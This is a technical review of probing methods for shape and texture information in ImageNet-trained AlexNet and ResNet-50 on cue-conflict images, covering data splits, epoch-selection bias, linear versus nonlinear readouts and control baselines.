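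In a different analysis, Hermann and colleagues excluded shared source pictures. They labeled each image by a vote among the five images with the closest activations, leaving out any image made from the same photograph or texture picture. In the pool3 layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels, the vote went to images that shared only the shape category 10.2% of the time and to images that shared only the texture category 12.6% of the time, so shape had no lead. These percentages aren't comparable to readout accuracies, because a vote among neighbors gives every activation the same weight, while a readout can give more weight to the informative ones. But they suggest that the lead for shape needs checking under a stricter split.

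A fairer analysis wouldn't require new readouts. The experimenter could report shape accuracy on the 120 or so validation images with a new photograph, and texture accuracy on the 400 with a new texture picture. The 120 images in a split come from only 16 photographs, so ten splits that hold out each photograph once would be better than five.

The standard deviation across the five splits probably understates how much the texture result would change with new texture pictures. Each validation set contains 40% of the images, so the five sets must overlap. With only three texture pictures per category, at least two splits must hold out the same picture.

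### Reporting the best epoch

Hermann and colleagues report each readout's highest validation accuracy during training. Hermann and Lampinen report the highest across both training and all 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. If they measured accuracy after each of the 250 epochs, they chose the highest of 36 × 250 = 9,000 values for each layer and feature.

The best of many noisy readings is biased upward. Suppose a readout's true accuracy is 70% throughout training. On 483 validation images, the standard error of one reading is

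$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 483} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

Taking the best accuracy from 90 epochs would overstate it by about 5 points on average if the readings were independent. The bias should be well below that, because successive epochs have nearly the same weights and are evaluated on the same images. It also varies between conditions, since a readout whose accuracy jumps around from epoch to epoch gains more from taking the best epoch than one whose accuracy settles down.

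Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly tested a closely related practice in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 hyperparameter settings and compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark. But for 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in their main results, the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They also note that the official PyTorch example for ImageNet keeps the epoch with the best accuracy on the same images it uses to report results.

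Given this result, picking the best epoch is no reason to doubt the main finding that shape is decodable far above 6.25%. But I wouldn't extend the result to small differences between readouts, because the advantage was largest relative to noise on a benchmark with only 4,076 examples, and the cue-conflict set is much smaller. Rankings also held when every model had the same chance to benefit, so the comparison between shape and texture needs equally thorough searches for both.

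The standard remedy is to use a third set of images to decide when to stop. In their demonstration on handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio used 10,000 images for this and reported the error on separate test images. With cue-conflict images, holding out one texture picture for testing and another for tuning leaves only one picture per category to learn from. A reasonable compromise is to choose the settings and the number of epochs on an inner split of the 716 training images, refit on all 716, and score the held-out images once. Reporting the accuracy at the final epoch next to the maximum takes no extra training and shows how much the selection mattered.

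### Should the readout be linear?

A readout with hidden layers could recover shape information that no weighted sum can. But, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns, a flexible enough readout can produce a positive result on its own. For example, a large enough network fitted to the raw pixels would recognize shape very well, but this would reveal nothing about the frozen network.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives a clear example, from models of molecules, of how the choice of readout can change a conclusion. The researchers removed from the activations everything that a linear model could use to predict a molecule's average atomic mass. Linear regression on what remained explained none of the variation in mass. Boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained 68% to 95% of it, because traces of the mass were still in the activations in nonlinear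 form. A researcher would therefore have judged the removal a success using linear regression but a failure using trees.

A linear readout can also miss structure that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes language-model studies in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes did, in several languages. So if a linear readout fails to find shape, the layer may still encode it in some other form.

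There is good reason to prefer a linear readout for ResNet-50's post-pool layer, because the network's own final classifier is linear and takes the same activations as input. The readout therefore tests whether a final classifier with different weights could have labeled by shape. The argument is weaker for AlexNet's pool3, because two hidden layers follow it and could use shape information that a linear readout misses.

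The available comparisons suggest that the choice between a linear and a nonlinear readout matters little in networks like these, though neither comparison used shape labels from photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a three-layer one on AlexNet's pool3 activations, with ImageNet classes as targets. Shape bias was 33.2% with the linear classifier and 29.8% with the three-layer one. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, which were trained on artificial binary inputs, readouts with 64 hidden units recovered a suppressed feature only slightly better than linear readouts did.

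The small number of training images is another reason to use a linear readout. A readout with a hidden layer of 64 units on ResNet-50's pre-pool activations would have 6.4 million weights in its first layer alone, with only 716 images to fit them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends preferring simple probes and being cautious when a nonlinear one succeeds where a linear one fails. It also recommends considering minimum description length, a criterion that Voita and Titov proposed for probes in 2020. This is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a readout, a label with 16 equally likely values takes 4 bits, so 716 labels take 2,864. A readout shortens the message, but the bits needed to describe the readout count too, so a more complicated readout is better only if its extra accuracy saves more bits than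 its extra complexity adds.

Linearity doesn't fully remove the problem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that with enough activations, even a random nonlinear network allows a linear readout of almost any smooth property of its input. In their simulation, a linear readout recovered the position of a point on a plane almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 hidden units, far fewer than the 2,048 activations of ResNet-50's smallest layer in these studies.

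They also suggest running the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the property and measuring how much of their variance it explains. The property explained 99% of the variance in a network with 1,024 hidden units trained with a weight penalty. In untrained networks the share leveled off near 20%, although the forward readout worked equally well in both. Applied to cue-conflict images, the reverse regression would measure how much of a layer's variance the shape label explains. A low share would be compatible with a successful shape readout and would mean that shape accounts for a small part of what the layer responds to, as one might expect in a network that labels by texture.

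### What a report should state

A reader can't interpret a decodability figure without the following details:

1. **The network.** Its architecture, training images, cropping and ImageNet accuracy. Hermann and colleagues trained two center-crop ResNet-50s with different shape biases, so "ResNet-50" isn't specific enough.
2. **The layer.** The number of activations, whether they come before or after the ReLU and the pooling, and any averaging, projection or rescaling.
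3. **The images.** How many there are, how many categories, the chance level, and whether same-category images are out.
4. **The split.** The training and validation counts, which source pictures are held out, and what share of the test images for *each* label has a source picture that also occurs in training.
5. **The fit.** The loss, the penalty, the optimizer, the number of epochs and the full grid of settings, and whether shape and texture got the same search.
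6. **The selection.** Which images determined the settings and the stopping point, and which images gave the final score. If they are the same images, the final-epoch accuracy belongs next to the maximum.
7. **The scores.** Shape and texture accuracy separately, with the spread across splits and the amount of overlap between those splits.
8. **The baselines.** The same procedure applied to an untrained network and to random labels.
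9. **Any nonlinear readout.** Its size, with the linear result for the same layer and split.

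## Comparing layers in AlexNet and ResNet-50

Hermann and colleagues fitted their readouts to two center-crop networks, an AlexNet with a shape bias of 37.5% and the ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 25.9%. Both networks label cue-conflict images mostly by texture. Shape was readable in both at well above the 6.25% expected by chance, but it became harder to read in the last layers before the output.

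### Shape and texture at each layer

The main comparison covers pool3, fc6 and fc7 in AlexNet and the pre-pool and post-pool activations in ResNet-50. The paper gives four readout accuracies as numbers and plots the others. The table lists those four alongside how often each network's own label matched the shape or the texture.

| | Shape readout | Texture readout | Shape match | Texture match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
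| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, pre-pool | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

The paper attributes its AlexNet figures to "the convolutional layers" in general, but the figures probably come from pool3, the only convolutional layer in its main chart.

Hermann and colleagues added readouts from every layer of AlexNet after two reviewers asked for the earlier layers. Shape accuracy is higher than texture accuracy in all the convolutional layers and changes little across them, while texture accuracy rises. Shape accuracy then falls in the fully connected layers. The ResNet-50 readouts cover only two points, before and after pooling, and shape accuracy is lower after pooling. The experiment therefore doesn't show how shape accuracy changes across the network's earlier blocks.

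Texture may become easier to read out in later layers because style transfer defines it by how strongly pairs of channels are active together. That measure is a product of two activations, which a linear readout can't compute because it only takes weighted sums. Early layers respond to single edges and colors, so a linear readout can recover little about texture from them, while later layers have already combined those responses.

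Shape may do well in the early layers because the readout can match outlines it was trained on. Style transfer leaves an object where it was in the photograph, so every image made from one bicycle photograph has the same outline in the same place. Most of the shape test images probably come from photographs that were also used in training, with other textures. Early activations are tied to positions in the image, so a readout could recognize those outlines by their location. If so, AlexNet's flat shape curve could hide a real improvement with depth.

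### What averaging over positions discards

Let $a_{cp}$ be the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$ on ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid, and let $\bar a_c$ be the average of that channel over the 49 positions, which is what the pooling step outputs. A pre-pool readout has a weight $w_{cp}$ for every channel and position. Leaving out the constant, its score for one category splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{c,p} w_{cp}\, a_{cp} \;=\; 49\sum_{c} \bar w_c\, \bar a_c \;+\; \sum_{c,p} (w_{cp} - \bar w_c)(a_{cp} - \bar a_c)$$

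The part with $\bar w_c \bar a_c$ needs only the averages, so a post-pool readout can compute it too. The other part depends on where each channel is more active than its own average. Pooling removes that information, which accounts for 98,304 of the 100,352 dimensions.

Averaging a channel over all positions can remove information about shape. For example, on a 3 × 3 grid, a channel that responds to horizontal strokes is 1 along the top row for a letter T, 1 along the bottom row for a letter L, and 0 elsewhere. A readout with weights of +1 on the top row and −1 on the bottom row scores the T at 3 and the L at −3, but the channel's average is 1/3 for both letters, so it doesn't distinguish them. A channel that responds to wrinkled skin is about equally active everywhere on an image covered in elephant texture, so its average is as informative as the full map.

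Averaging over the 49 positions also changes the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a channel responds to its pattern with strength $m$, and each position has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the pattern fills the frame, the average has signal $m$ and noise $\sigma/7$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is seven times that of a single position. If the pattern is an object part at one position, the average has signal $m/49$ and noise $\sigma/7$, so its ratio is one seventh of the ratio at that position. Noise at neighboring positions is correlated in a real network, so the actual difference would be smaller.

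Some shape information doesn't depend on position, though. A late channel can respond to an entire arrangement of parts, such as two wheels and a frame, and its average over positions still shows that the arrangement is present. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that readouts of object class from single positions in ResNet-50 did poorly in early layers and much better toward the end, so a single late position, one of 49, contains a good deal of information about the class. The readouts didn't separate shape from texture, so that information could be of either kind.

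Hermann and colleagues also ran their neighbor vote on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 variant, which gives some idea of what dominates after pooling. The vote went to images that shared only the texture category 60.5% of the time and to images that shared only the shape category 4.3% of the time. In AlexNet's pool3, the two rates were nearly equal. Most of the distance between two images in the ResNet layer therefore seems to reflect texture, even though a readout can learn to pick out the directions that carry shape.

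The comparison before and after ResNet-50's average pooling is the easiest layer comparison in the experiment to interpret. Shape accuracy drops after pooling, and overfitting is an unlikely cause because it should hurt the larger pre-pool readout more. The drop is therefore good evidence that the arrangement of activations over the grid contained shape information that a weighted sum cannot recover from the averages.

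### Whether the classification layers "remove" shape

Hermann and colleagues took the falling curves to suggest that the networks' classification layers "remove shape information". A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked what "remove" meant. The reviewer supposed that the last layer can't alter the representations before it and can only prefer one over another, and recommended more modest conclusions.

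The objection is correct for the output layer, which computes scores from activations without changing the activations. But fc6 and fc7 compute new activations, which may lack information that their inputs had. The researchers replied that they meant decodability: shape is easier to decode from pool3 than from the fully connected layers, and harder to decode after each of those layers than before it. They also wrote that the layers "down-weighted" shape, which describes the evidence better.

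The weight matrix for fc6 has 9,216 columns and 4,096 rows, so at least 5,120 directions in pool3 have no effect on fc6, and any shape information in those directions would be lost. The weight matrix for fc7 is square, with 4,096 rows and columns, and almost every square matrix is invertible. Before the ReLU, fc7 therefore almost certainly contains all the information in fc6, and a weighted sum could recover it.

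The paper mentions a ReLU for fc6 but not for fc7. If the researchers read fc7 before its ReLU, the fall from fc6 to fc7 would mean that fc7 shrank the directions that carry shape, not that it destroyed shape information. A readout needs large weights to amplify such directions, and these are hard to learn with a weight penalty and only 716 training images.

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) studies vision-language models, in which an image network passes its activations to a language model. The researchers showed the models grayscale pictures of objects and tried to read out each object's usual color, such as yellow for a banana. In one model, Molmo, the color was hard to read from the image network after it had been trained with the language model. From the first layer of the language model onward, the color was almost as easy to read as in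 CLIP, the image network that Molmo started from. The researchers describe the dip as a change in linear accessibility and note that a nonlinear readout might have recovered more. Likewise, a nonlinear readout might recover more shape information from AlexNet than a linear one does.

Hermann and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of texture in the fully connected layers of the same AlexNet. In the supplement to their paper, texture accuracy increases there, but in their answer to the reviewer about "remove", it stays roughly constant. A rise that was small relative to the variation between splits would fit both accounts. Texture accuracy doesn't fall along with shape accuracy in either account, so the fully connected layers don't simply make everything harder to read out.

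Hermann and Lampinen found that color, shape and texture all became less decodable through the fully connected layers of an untrained AlexNet. On Navon letters, readouts of both the large and the small letter were above 60% at the last convolutional layer, where chance is 4.3%, and then fell but stayed above chance. The architecture alone can therefore make shape less decodable in later layers. Training seems to spare texture from this decline. The two studies used different image sets, so one can't subtract one decodability curve from the other.

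Hermann and colleagues bypassed the fully connected layers of another AlexNet by fitting a linear ImageNet classifier to its pool3 activations, which provides a direct test of whether those layers cause the texture labels. The linear classifier's shape match was 18.2%, compared with 17.5% for the three-layer classifier, and its texture match was 36.5%, compared with 41.2%. If the loss of shape in fc6 and fc7 were the main cause of texture labeling, shape match should have risen much more. The linear classifier had direct access to pool3 but still made little use of the shape information there, because training on ordinary ImageNet photographs did little to favor it.

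### Why readout accuracy and shape match aren't like for like

In both networks, the shape readout is right about four times as often as the network's own label matches the shape. The two rates come from different tasks, so the gap between them, 50.5 points for ResNet-50, doesn't measure how much shape information the network has but doesn't use.

The readout is trained on cue-conflict images, while the network's classifier was trained only on ordinary photographs. Some of the gap between them therefore comes from this difference in training. The experimenter also trains the readout to report a particular cue, whereas a network trained on photographs can use any cue that helps classify them.

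The network also has to give one label per image, which can match the shape or the texture but not both, while the experimenter fits a separate readout for each. Shape match and texture match therefore can't add up to more than 100%, but the two pre-pool accuracies for ResNet-50 add up to 147.1%. Hermann and colleagues used the same held-out images for both labels, so both readouts must have been right on at least 47.1% of them. On those images, the activations contain enough information to name both the shape and the texture. A network that encoded both cues perfectly but chose between them at random would have a shape match of 50%.

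The classes differ as well. A 16-way readout assigns all its probability to the 16 categories, whereas the network also assigns probability to ImageNet classes outside them. The network's answer is the category whose ImageNet classes have the highest total probability, even if that total is small. If a network gives 90% to classes outside all 16 categories, 4% to elephants, 3% to cats and the rest to other categories, the procedure counts its answer as "elephant". The categories are also unequal in size, since "dog" includes every breed in ImageNet and others cover only a few classes.

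ResNet-50 has a further mismatch, because its final classifier never receives the pre-pool activations. The post-pool readout is therefore the right one to compare with the network's label, and its shape accuracy is lower than 66.2%.

A 16-way readout fitted to ordinary photographs of the 16 categories and tested on cue-conflict images would remove some of these differences. It would have the same 16 options as the shape readout but no training on conflicting cues. If it mostly chose the texture category, the 66.2% would depend largely on training the readout to look for shape. The original result would still be evidence that the layer encodes shape, but the 50.5 points would be a poor measure of how much of that shape information goes unused.

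### Object properties in visual cortex

Neuroscientists had already tested whether later stages of visual processing lose information that isn't needed for recognition. In primates, the pathway for recognizing objects runs from area V1 at the back of the brain through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in later areas respond to wider parts of the visual field, and many researchers expected IT to represent an object's category but lose information about its position, size and pose.

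Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo tested this expectation in 2016, and *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* (Yamins, 2025) presents the results. They recorded from V4 and IT in macaques viewing images of 64 objects from eight categories, placed at varying positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds. Linear readouts from IT beat readouts from V4 and from a model of V1 on every property they measured, including horizontal position and rotation. The order reversed for position and orientation in simple grating patterns, where the V1 model did best. Position is a "low-level" property only when the image is simple enough to locate the object without separating it from a cluttered scene.

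The same researchers trained a convolutional network to categorize objects. Readouts of position, size and rotation improved with each successive layer. They also improved as the network got better at categorizing, even though the category doesn't depend on position.

Later work supports this. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that object training made an object's vertical position 20.5% more decodable from IT. In people, *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* found that brain scans of high-level visual areas predicted an object's position about as accurately as scans of low-level areas.

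So training a network to recognize objects doesn't generally remove all information except the category. In AlexNet, though, the accuracy of decoding shape stayed flat through the convolutional layers and then fell. Shape should have been at least as easy to decode as position, because it is evidence of category. The images may explain part of the difference. Hong and colleagues varied the positions of their objects, so an early layer couldn't match outlines by location, and their images had no texture from a competing category.

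The brain-scan study also helps explain why the loss in ResNet-50 occurs at pooling. Its introduction argues that neurons with wide receptive fields (the regions of the image that affect each neuron) can still preserve position information in their combined activity, provided that their fields overlap and cover the whole scene. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer meets this condition, with 49 overlapping views of the image in every channel, but global average pooling replaces each channel's 49 values with one number.

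### Later readouts, mostly from vision transformers

More recent layer-by-layer studies have mostly used vision transformers, which cut the image into small patches and keep separate activations for each patch in every layer. Experimenters can therefore read out what the network encodes at each location. These studies used labels other than the 16 cue-conflict categories, so their accuracies aren't comparable with 77.9% or 66.2%, but the order in which properties become readable is still informative.

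*From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes readouts of object boundaries and of distance from the camera in one vision transformer. The boundary score, which is 1 when the readout neither misses nor invents boundaries, rose from 0.527 at layer 0 to 0.739 at layer 3. The distance readout was most accurate at layer 8, with an average error of 0.875 meters, compared with about 1.07 meters for the same architecture with random weights. Boundaries thus became readable in earlier layers than distance. A nonlinear distance readout with 257 times as many parameters did worse on the test images, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

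*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports how accurately linear readouts classified textures from an early, a middle and a deep layer of several convolutional networks and transformers. The images were synthetic versions of texture photographs at several levels of complexity, and accuracy rose with complexity. The researchers also concluded that linear readouts missed relations between the image sets that a nonlinear measure detected, so texture coding could differ between layers even if linear readouts were equally accurate at all of them.

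An image-level label such as "bicycle" also can't test whether a layer encodes which pixels belong to the object, as *Shape or Texture* (2021) points out. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing this. For every layer of 25 pretrained transformers, the researchers fitted a linear readout that classified each patch of a photograph as object or background. They then refilled the object and the background with random textures or plain colors and tested the same readouts on the results without refitting them. A readout that relied on texture should fail on the new images.

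The best readouts classified about 98% of patches correctly on ordinary photographs, and for several networks accuracy didn't fall at all when the textures changed. Networks with random weights did much worse. Accuracy on photographs rose over the first few layers, peaked around the middle, and in some networks declined toward the end. Readouts from the earliest layers did better than trivial guesses on photographs but were near chance on the retextured images, apparently because they relied on surface features that tend to occur with objects in photographs. This is a reason to doubt early-layer shape accuracies from tests that reuse the same outlines.

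The networks trained to recognize ImageNet objects tended to lose the most accuracy when the textures changed, though DeiT III lost relatively little. The overall pattern fits the texture bias of ImageNet classifiers, and DeiT III's result suggests that the details of training matter as much as the task.

The same researchers also fitted new readouts directly to images that isolated a single cue, such as convexity (which side of a curved border bulges outward). For several cues, including convexity, symmetry and parallel edges, these did much better than the readouts fitted to photographs, so the layers contained information that the photograph-trained readouts had not learned to use. Hermann and colleagues' shape readouts were also fitted directly, to images in which only shape predicted the label.

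## Checking against untrained networks and random labels

The shape readouts on AlexNet and ResNet-50 did far better than guessing, but that doesn't show that the networks learned shape from ImageNet training. Shape might have been readable before training, which can be tested by fitting the same readout to an untrained network. The readout might also have memorized the source photographs, which can be tested by fitting it to random labels. Hermann and colleagues used only trained networks and true labels in their main analysis, so it doesn't rule out either possibility.

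### Why random weights preserve shape

A filter with random weights is a poor edge detector, but it still responds differently to different patches. A layer with 256 random filters gives 256 responses to each patch, and two images with the same outline in the same place produce similar responses along that outline.

Alain and Bengio measured this effect on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, all with their random initial weights. The test error of a linear probe fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% in the deeper random layers, and most of the gain came at the first ReLU. A random convolution on its own can't help a linear probe, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of pixels is another weighted sum of pixels. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives the probe features it couldn't compute from the pixels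 itself.

### Decodability before training

Hermann and Lampinen fitted readouts to AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights. They then trained the same architectures to classify a single feature of synthetic images and fitted readouts again.

On Navon letters, where chance is 4.3%, readouts from the untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer scored above 60% for both shape and texture. Readouts from the untrained ResNet-50 scored about 25% before the final pooling and slightly lower after it. On Trifeature, color was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. Color could be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

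A few details of this baseline affect how far it transfers:

- The researchers narrowed AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers in proportion to the number of classes, from 4,096 units to 95 for Navon letters and 29 for Trifeature. Squeezing 9,216 activations into 95 would make almost anything harder to read out. The drop they found through the untrained fully connected layers is therefore weaker evidence about the full-width AlexNet than it looks.
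- They normalized the images for trained networks but not for untrained ones. The search over learning rates and penalties probably compensates for some of the difference in scale.
- They kept the starting weights fixed across experiments. If the untrained network is the one that training then changed, the before-and-after comparison is clean, but it depends on one random draw. Several draws would show how much the baseline varies.

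An untrained ResNet-50 may score low partly because its activations are badly scaled. In PyTorch, the running averages used for batch normalization start at default values, so in evaluation mode the normalization does nothing and activations can drift in scale from block to block. Passing some images through the network before switching to evaluation mode, without changing its weights, would set those averages.

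### Enhancement and suppression

Hermann and Lampinen call a feature *enhanced* if it is more decodable after training than before, and *suppressed* if it is less so. In both architectures, training enhanced the feature that the network had to classify, unless that feature was already as decodable as it could be. Training suppressed the other features, though they could still be decoded above chance. For instance, after an AlexNet learned to name the large letter, the small letters were less decodable from it than before training.

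So above-chance decodability is compatible with suppression. A shape readout on an ImageNet network could reach 66% while the same network had given 75% before training, and then the right description would be that training had removed accessible shape information and left a good deal behind. (The 75% is invented. The main comparison has no untrained ResNet-50 to check against.)

Training doesn't always suppress the features a network isn't trained to classify. In the network that Hong and colleagues trained on object categories, position and size became more decodable with training, perhaps because finding an object in a cluttered scene helps to classify it. In Trifeature, by contrast, a triangle's color is useless for classifying its shape, so nothing in the task favors keeping it.

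Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole layers by correlating how far apart two networks place the same pairs of images. Networks trained on one Trifeature task were more similar to an untrained network than to networks trained on another task. Much of a layer's structure evidently comes from the images and the architecture.

### When two features predict the same label

To imitate photographs, where shape and texture usually agree, Hermann and Lampinen made Trifeature sets in which two features both predicted the label perfectly.

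When two features both predicted the label, color became far more decodable than shape, and shape far more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. Training could even make the less decodable feature harder to decode than it was before training. For example, shape became less decodable from AlexNet's pool3 and fc6 when color also predicted the label, although shape predicted it perfectly.

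They then kept one feature perfectly predictive and varied how often a second one agreed with it. The amount of agreement hardly mattered over most of the range. The second feature was generally preserved or suppressed, and was slightly enhanced only when it agreed 90% of the time.

In a further experiment, neither feature predicted the label perfectly. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could extract the "easy" feature from the first half, but the "hard" feature in the second half required an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The experimenters trained a small five-layer network on 256 examples. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure how much the network used each feature, they tested it on data in which the other feature was uninformative.

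The network preferred the easy feature once it was 80% predictive. This was a costly choice. When the two features disagree, the hard one is right with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 69\%$$

so the best policy is to always follow the hard feature, which gives 90% accuracy against 80% for the easy one. Untrained decodability again matched the preference. In a run with the easy feature at 65%, a readout could recover it about 75% of the time before training (chance is 50%), but couldn't recover the hard one. The network learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it picked up the harder one.

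### Why this doesn't explain texture bias

The feature most decodable before training is not always the one a network uses after training. In Trifeature, shape was more decodable than texture before training, and the trained networks favored shape. The same pattern would predict that ImageNet networks label by shape, but they label by texture.

The architecture doesn't seem to prevent the networks from learning shape, since both learned it when Hermann and colleagues trained them on it directly. The researchers traced the texture bias to ImageNet training.

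Their augmentation experiments support this. Standard training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of a photograph. These crops often cut through the object's outline and leave its surface intact. Replacing them with central crops raised the shape bias in all four architectures they tried, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50. Restricting crops to at least 64% of the image and adding color distortion, blur and noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 48.7%. Stronger and longer augmentation raised it to 62.2%, with shape match up from 11.7% to 38.3% and texture match down from 48.4% to 23.3%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

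These ResNet-50s all have the same architecture and start from random weights, so their decodability before training should be about the same. Yet after training, some are texture-biased and one is clearly shape-biased. The training images can therefore override any effect that decodability before training has on the bias.

The rule could still be partly right if the Trifeature order doesn't hold for photographs. Trifeature textures are simple patterns confined to the object, while fur or foliage can fill much of a photograph. Texture may also be the better predictor in ImageNet, which has many dog breeds of similar shape. Reading out both cues from an untrained network on the cue-conflict images would test whether the order changes. Testing the second explanation requires knowing how well each cue predicts ImageNet labels, which nobody can measure directly from the photographs.

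### Ease of extraction against predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two influences on which features a network relies on. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data from two hidden features, one more predictive and one more available, and made a feature more available by amplifying it. They compared each network's reliance on the features with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

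With enough amplification, networks preferred the less predictive feature, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear networks were relatively unbiased. The researchers also derived the direction of the bias for a very wide two-layer ReLU network. If feature $i$ has amplification $a_i$ and its class means lie at $\pm\mu_i$, the network leans on feature 1 more than on feature 2 when

$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2$$

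$\mu$ grows with predictivity, from about 0.84 for a feature that is right 80% of the time to 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. The less predictive feature therefore has more influence once its amplification is more than 1.28 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5 times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the two features' influence first differs in a ninth derivative, so the result indicates the direction of the bias but little about its size.

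For images, they used area as a form of availability. A ResNet-18 trained on images of a colored circle and a colored square favored the larger object even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In photographs of birds against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its color made networks better at classifying the bird when bird and background conflicted. They also describe an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues (2022) with conflicting shapes and textures, in which networks chose shape more often as the background texture faded. This fits Burgert and colleagues' objection that a texture covering the whole frame has an advantage in cue-conflict images.

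Availability is a plausible account of texture bias, but it risks becoming another name for whatever the network prefers. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a measure of availability rose when the researchers made a cue more predictive, so the measure does not separate availability from predictiveness. The measure also missed a cue that the network learned later than another one, which is a serious limitation for photographs, where color, background and texture all compete. Decodability from an untrained network does not depend on how predictive a cue is, because it is fixed before the network is trained on any labels.

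The simple version of the rule also fails in some synthetic experiments. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report color, texture and shape all at once, then measured how much of a layer's variance each feature explained. In convolutional networks without shortcuts, color dominated, as expected of the easiest feature. In ResNets, shape dominated, although it was the slowest to learn. When the images contained three objects and the labels had only two values, color and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds of network.

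*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that computes an easy and a hard feature perfectly. The easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5%. This limits what the reverse regression proposed by Kutluozen and colleagues can show, because a network might depend completely on shape even if shape explained only 5% of a layer's variance.

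### Random labels

Even a large margin over an untrained network leaves some doubt about the readout's own contribution. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this for probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. A probe can learn such tags only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They define

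$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on true labels} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy but greatly increases the probe's capacity to memorize, which is another reason to prefer linear readouts. Limiting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix to 10 raised selectivity to 33.0 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Dropout, the usual remedy, didn't reliably help the probes with hidden layers.

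In the cue-conflict set, source photographs take the place of words. The experimenter shuffles the 16 shape labels among the 160 photographs, keeping ten photographs per label, and gives every image the label of its source photograph. A bicycle photograph might then be labeled "clock" in all its textures. The readout can learn these labels only by recognizing individual photographs.

How well could it do? On the split that Hermann and colleagues appear to have used, three quarters of the validation images come from photographs that also occur in training. Perfect recognition of those, and guessing on the rest, gives

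$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 6.25 \approx 76.6\%$$

The same ceiling applies to a readout that only memorizes photographs with their *true* labels. AlexNet's shape accuracy of 77.9% is barely above it and ResNet-50's 66.2% is below it, so the shape results could reflect 160 particular outlines more than 16 kinds of shape. Memorizing can't explain the texture accuracies of 65.6% and 80.9%, because only a sixth of the validation images for texture use a familiar picture, which puts the ceiling at about 21.9%.

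Here is what the control might show for two layers, with invented numbers:

| | True shape labels | Shuffled by photograph | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Layer B | 72% | 66% | 6 |

The readout on layer A passes the random-label check. It does poorly when photographs are given random labels, so its success with the true labels must come mostly from something that photographs of the same category share. Layer B's readout is more accurate but fails the check, because it does nearly as well with random labels. Its six-point margin amounts to about 29 of the 480 validation images.

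A different control shuffles labels image by image, so a readout should score about 6.25% on held-out images, whatever the layer encodes. This control can't reveal memorized photographs, since images of one photograph no longer share a label. It can catch mistakes, such as validation images left in the training set, and it measures how much reporting the best epoch raises the score. If the best epoch on shuffled labels reaches 9%, choosing the epoch adds almost three points at that level. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind on language models. One gives all the states at the same position in a chain of reasoning a single random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position.

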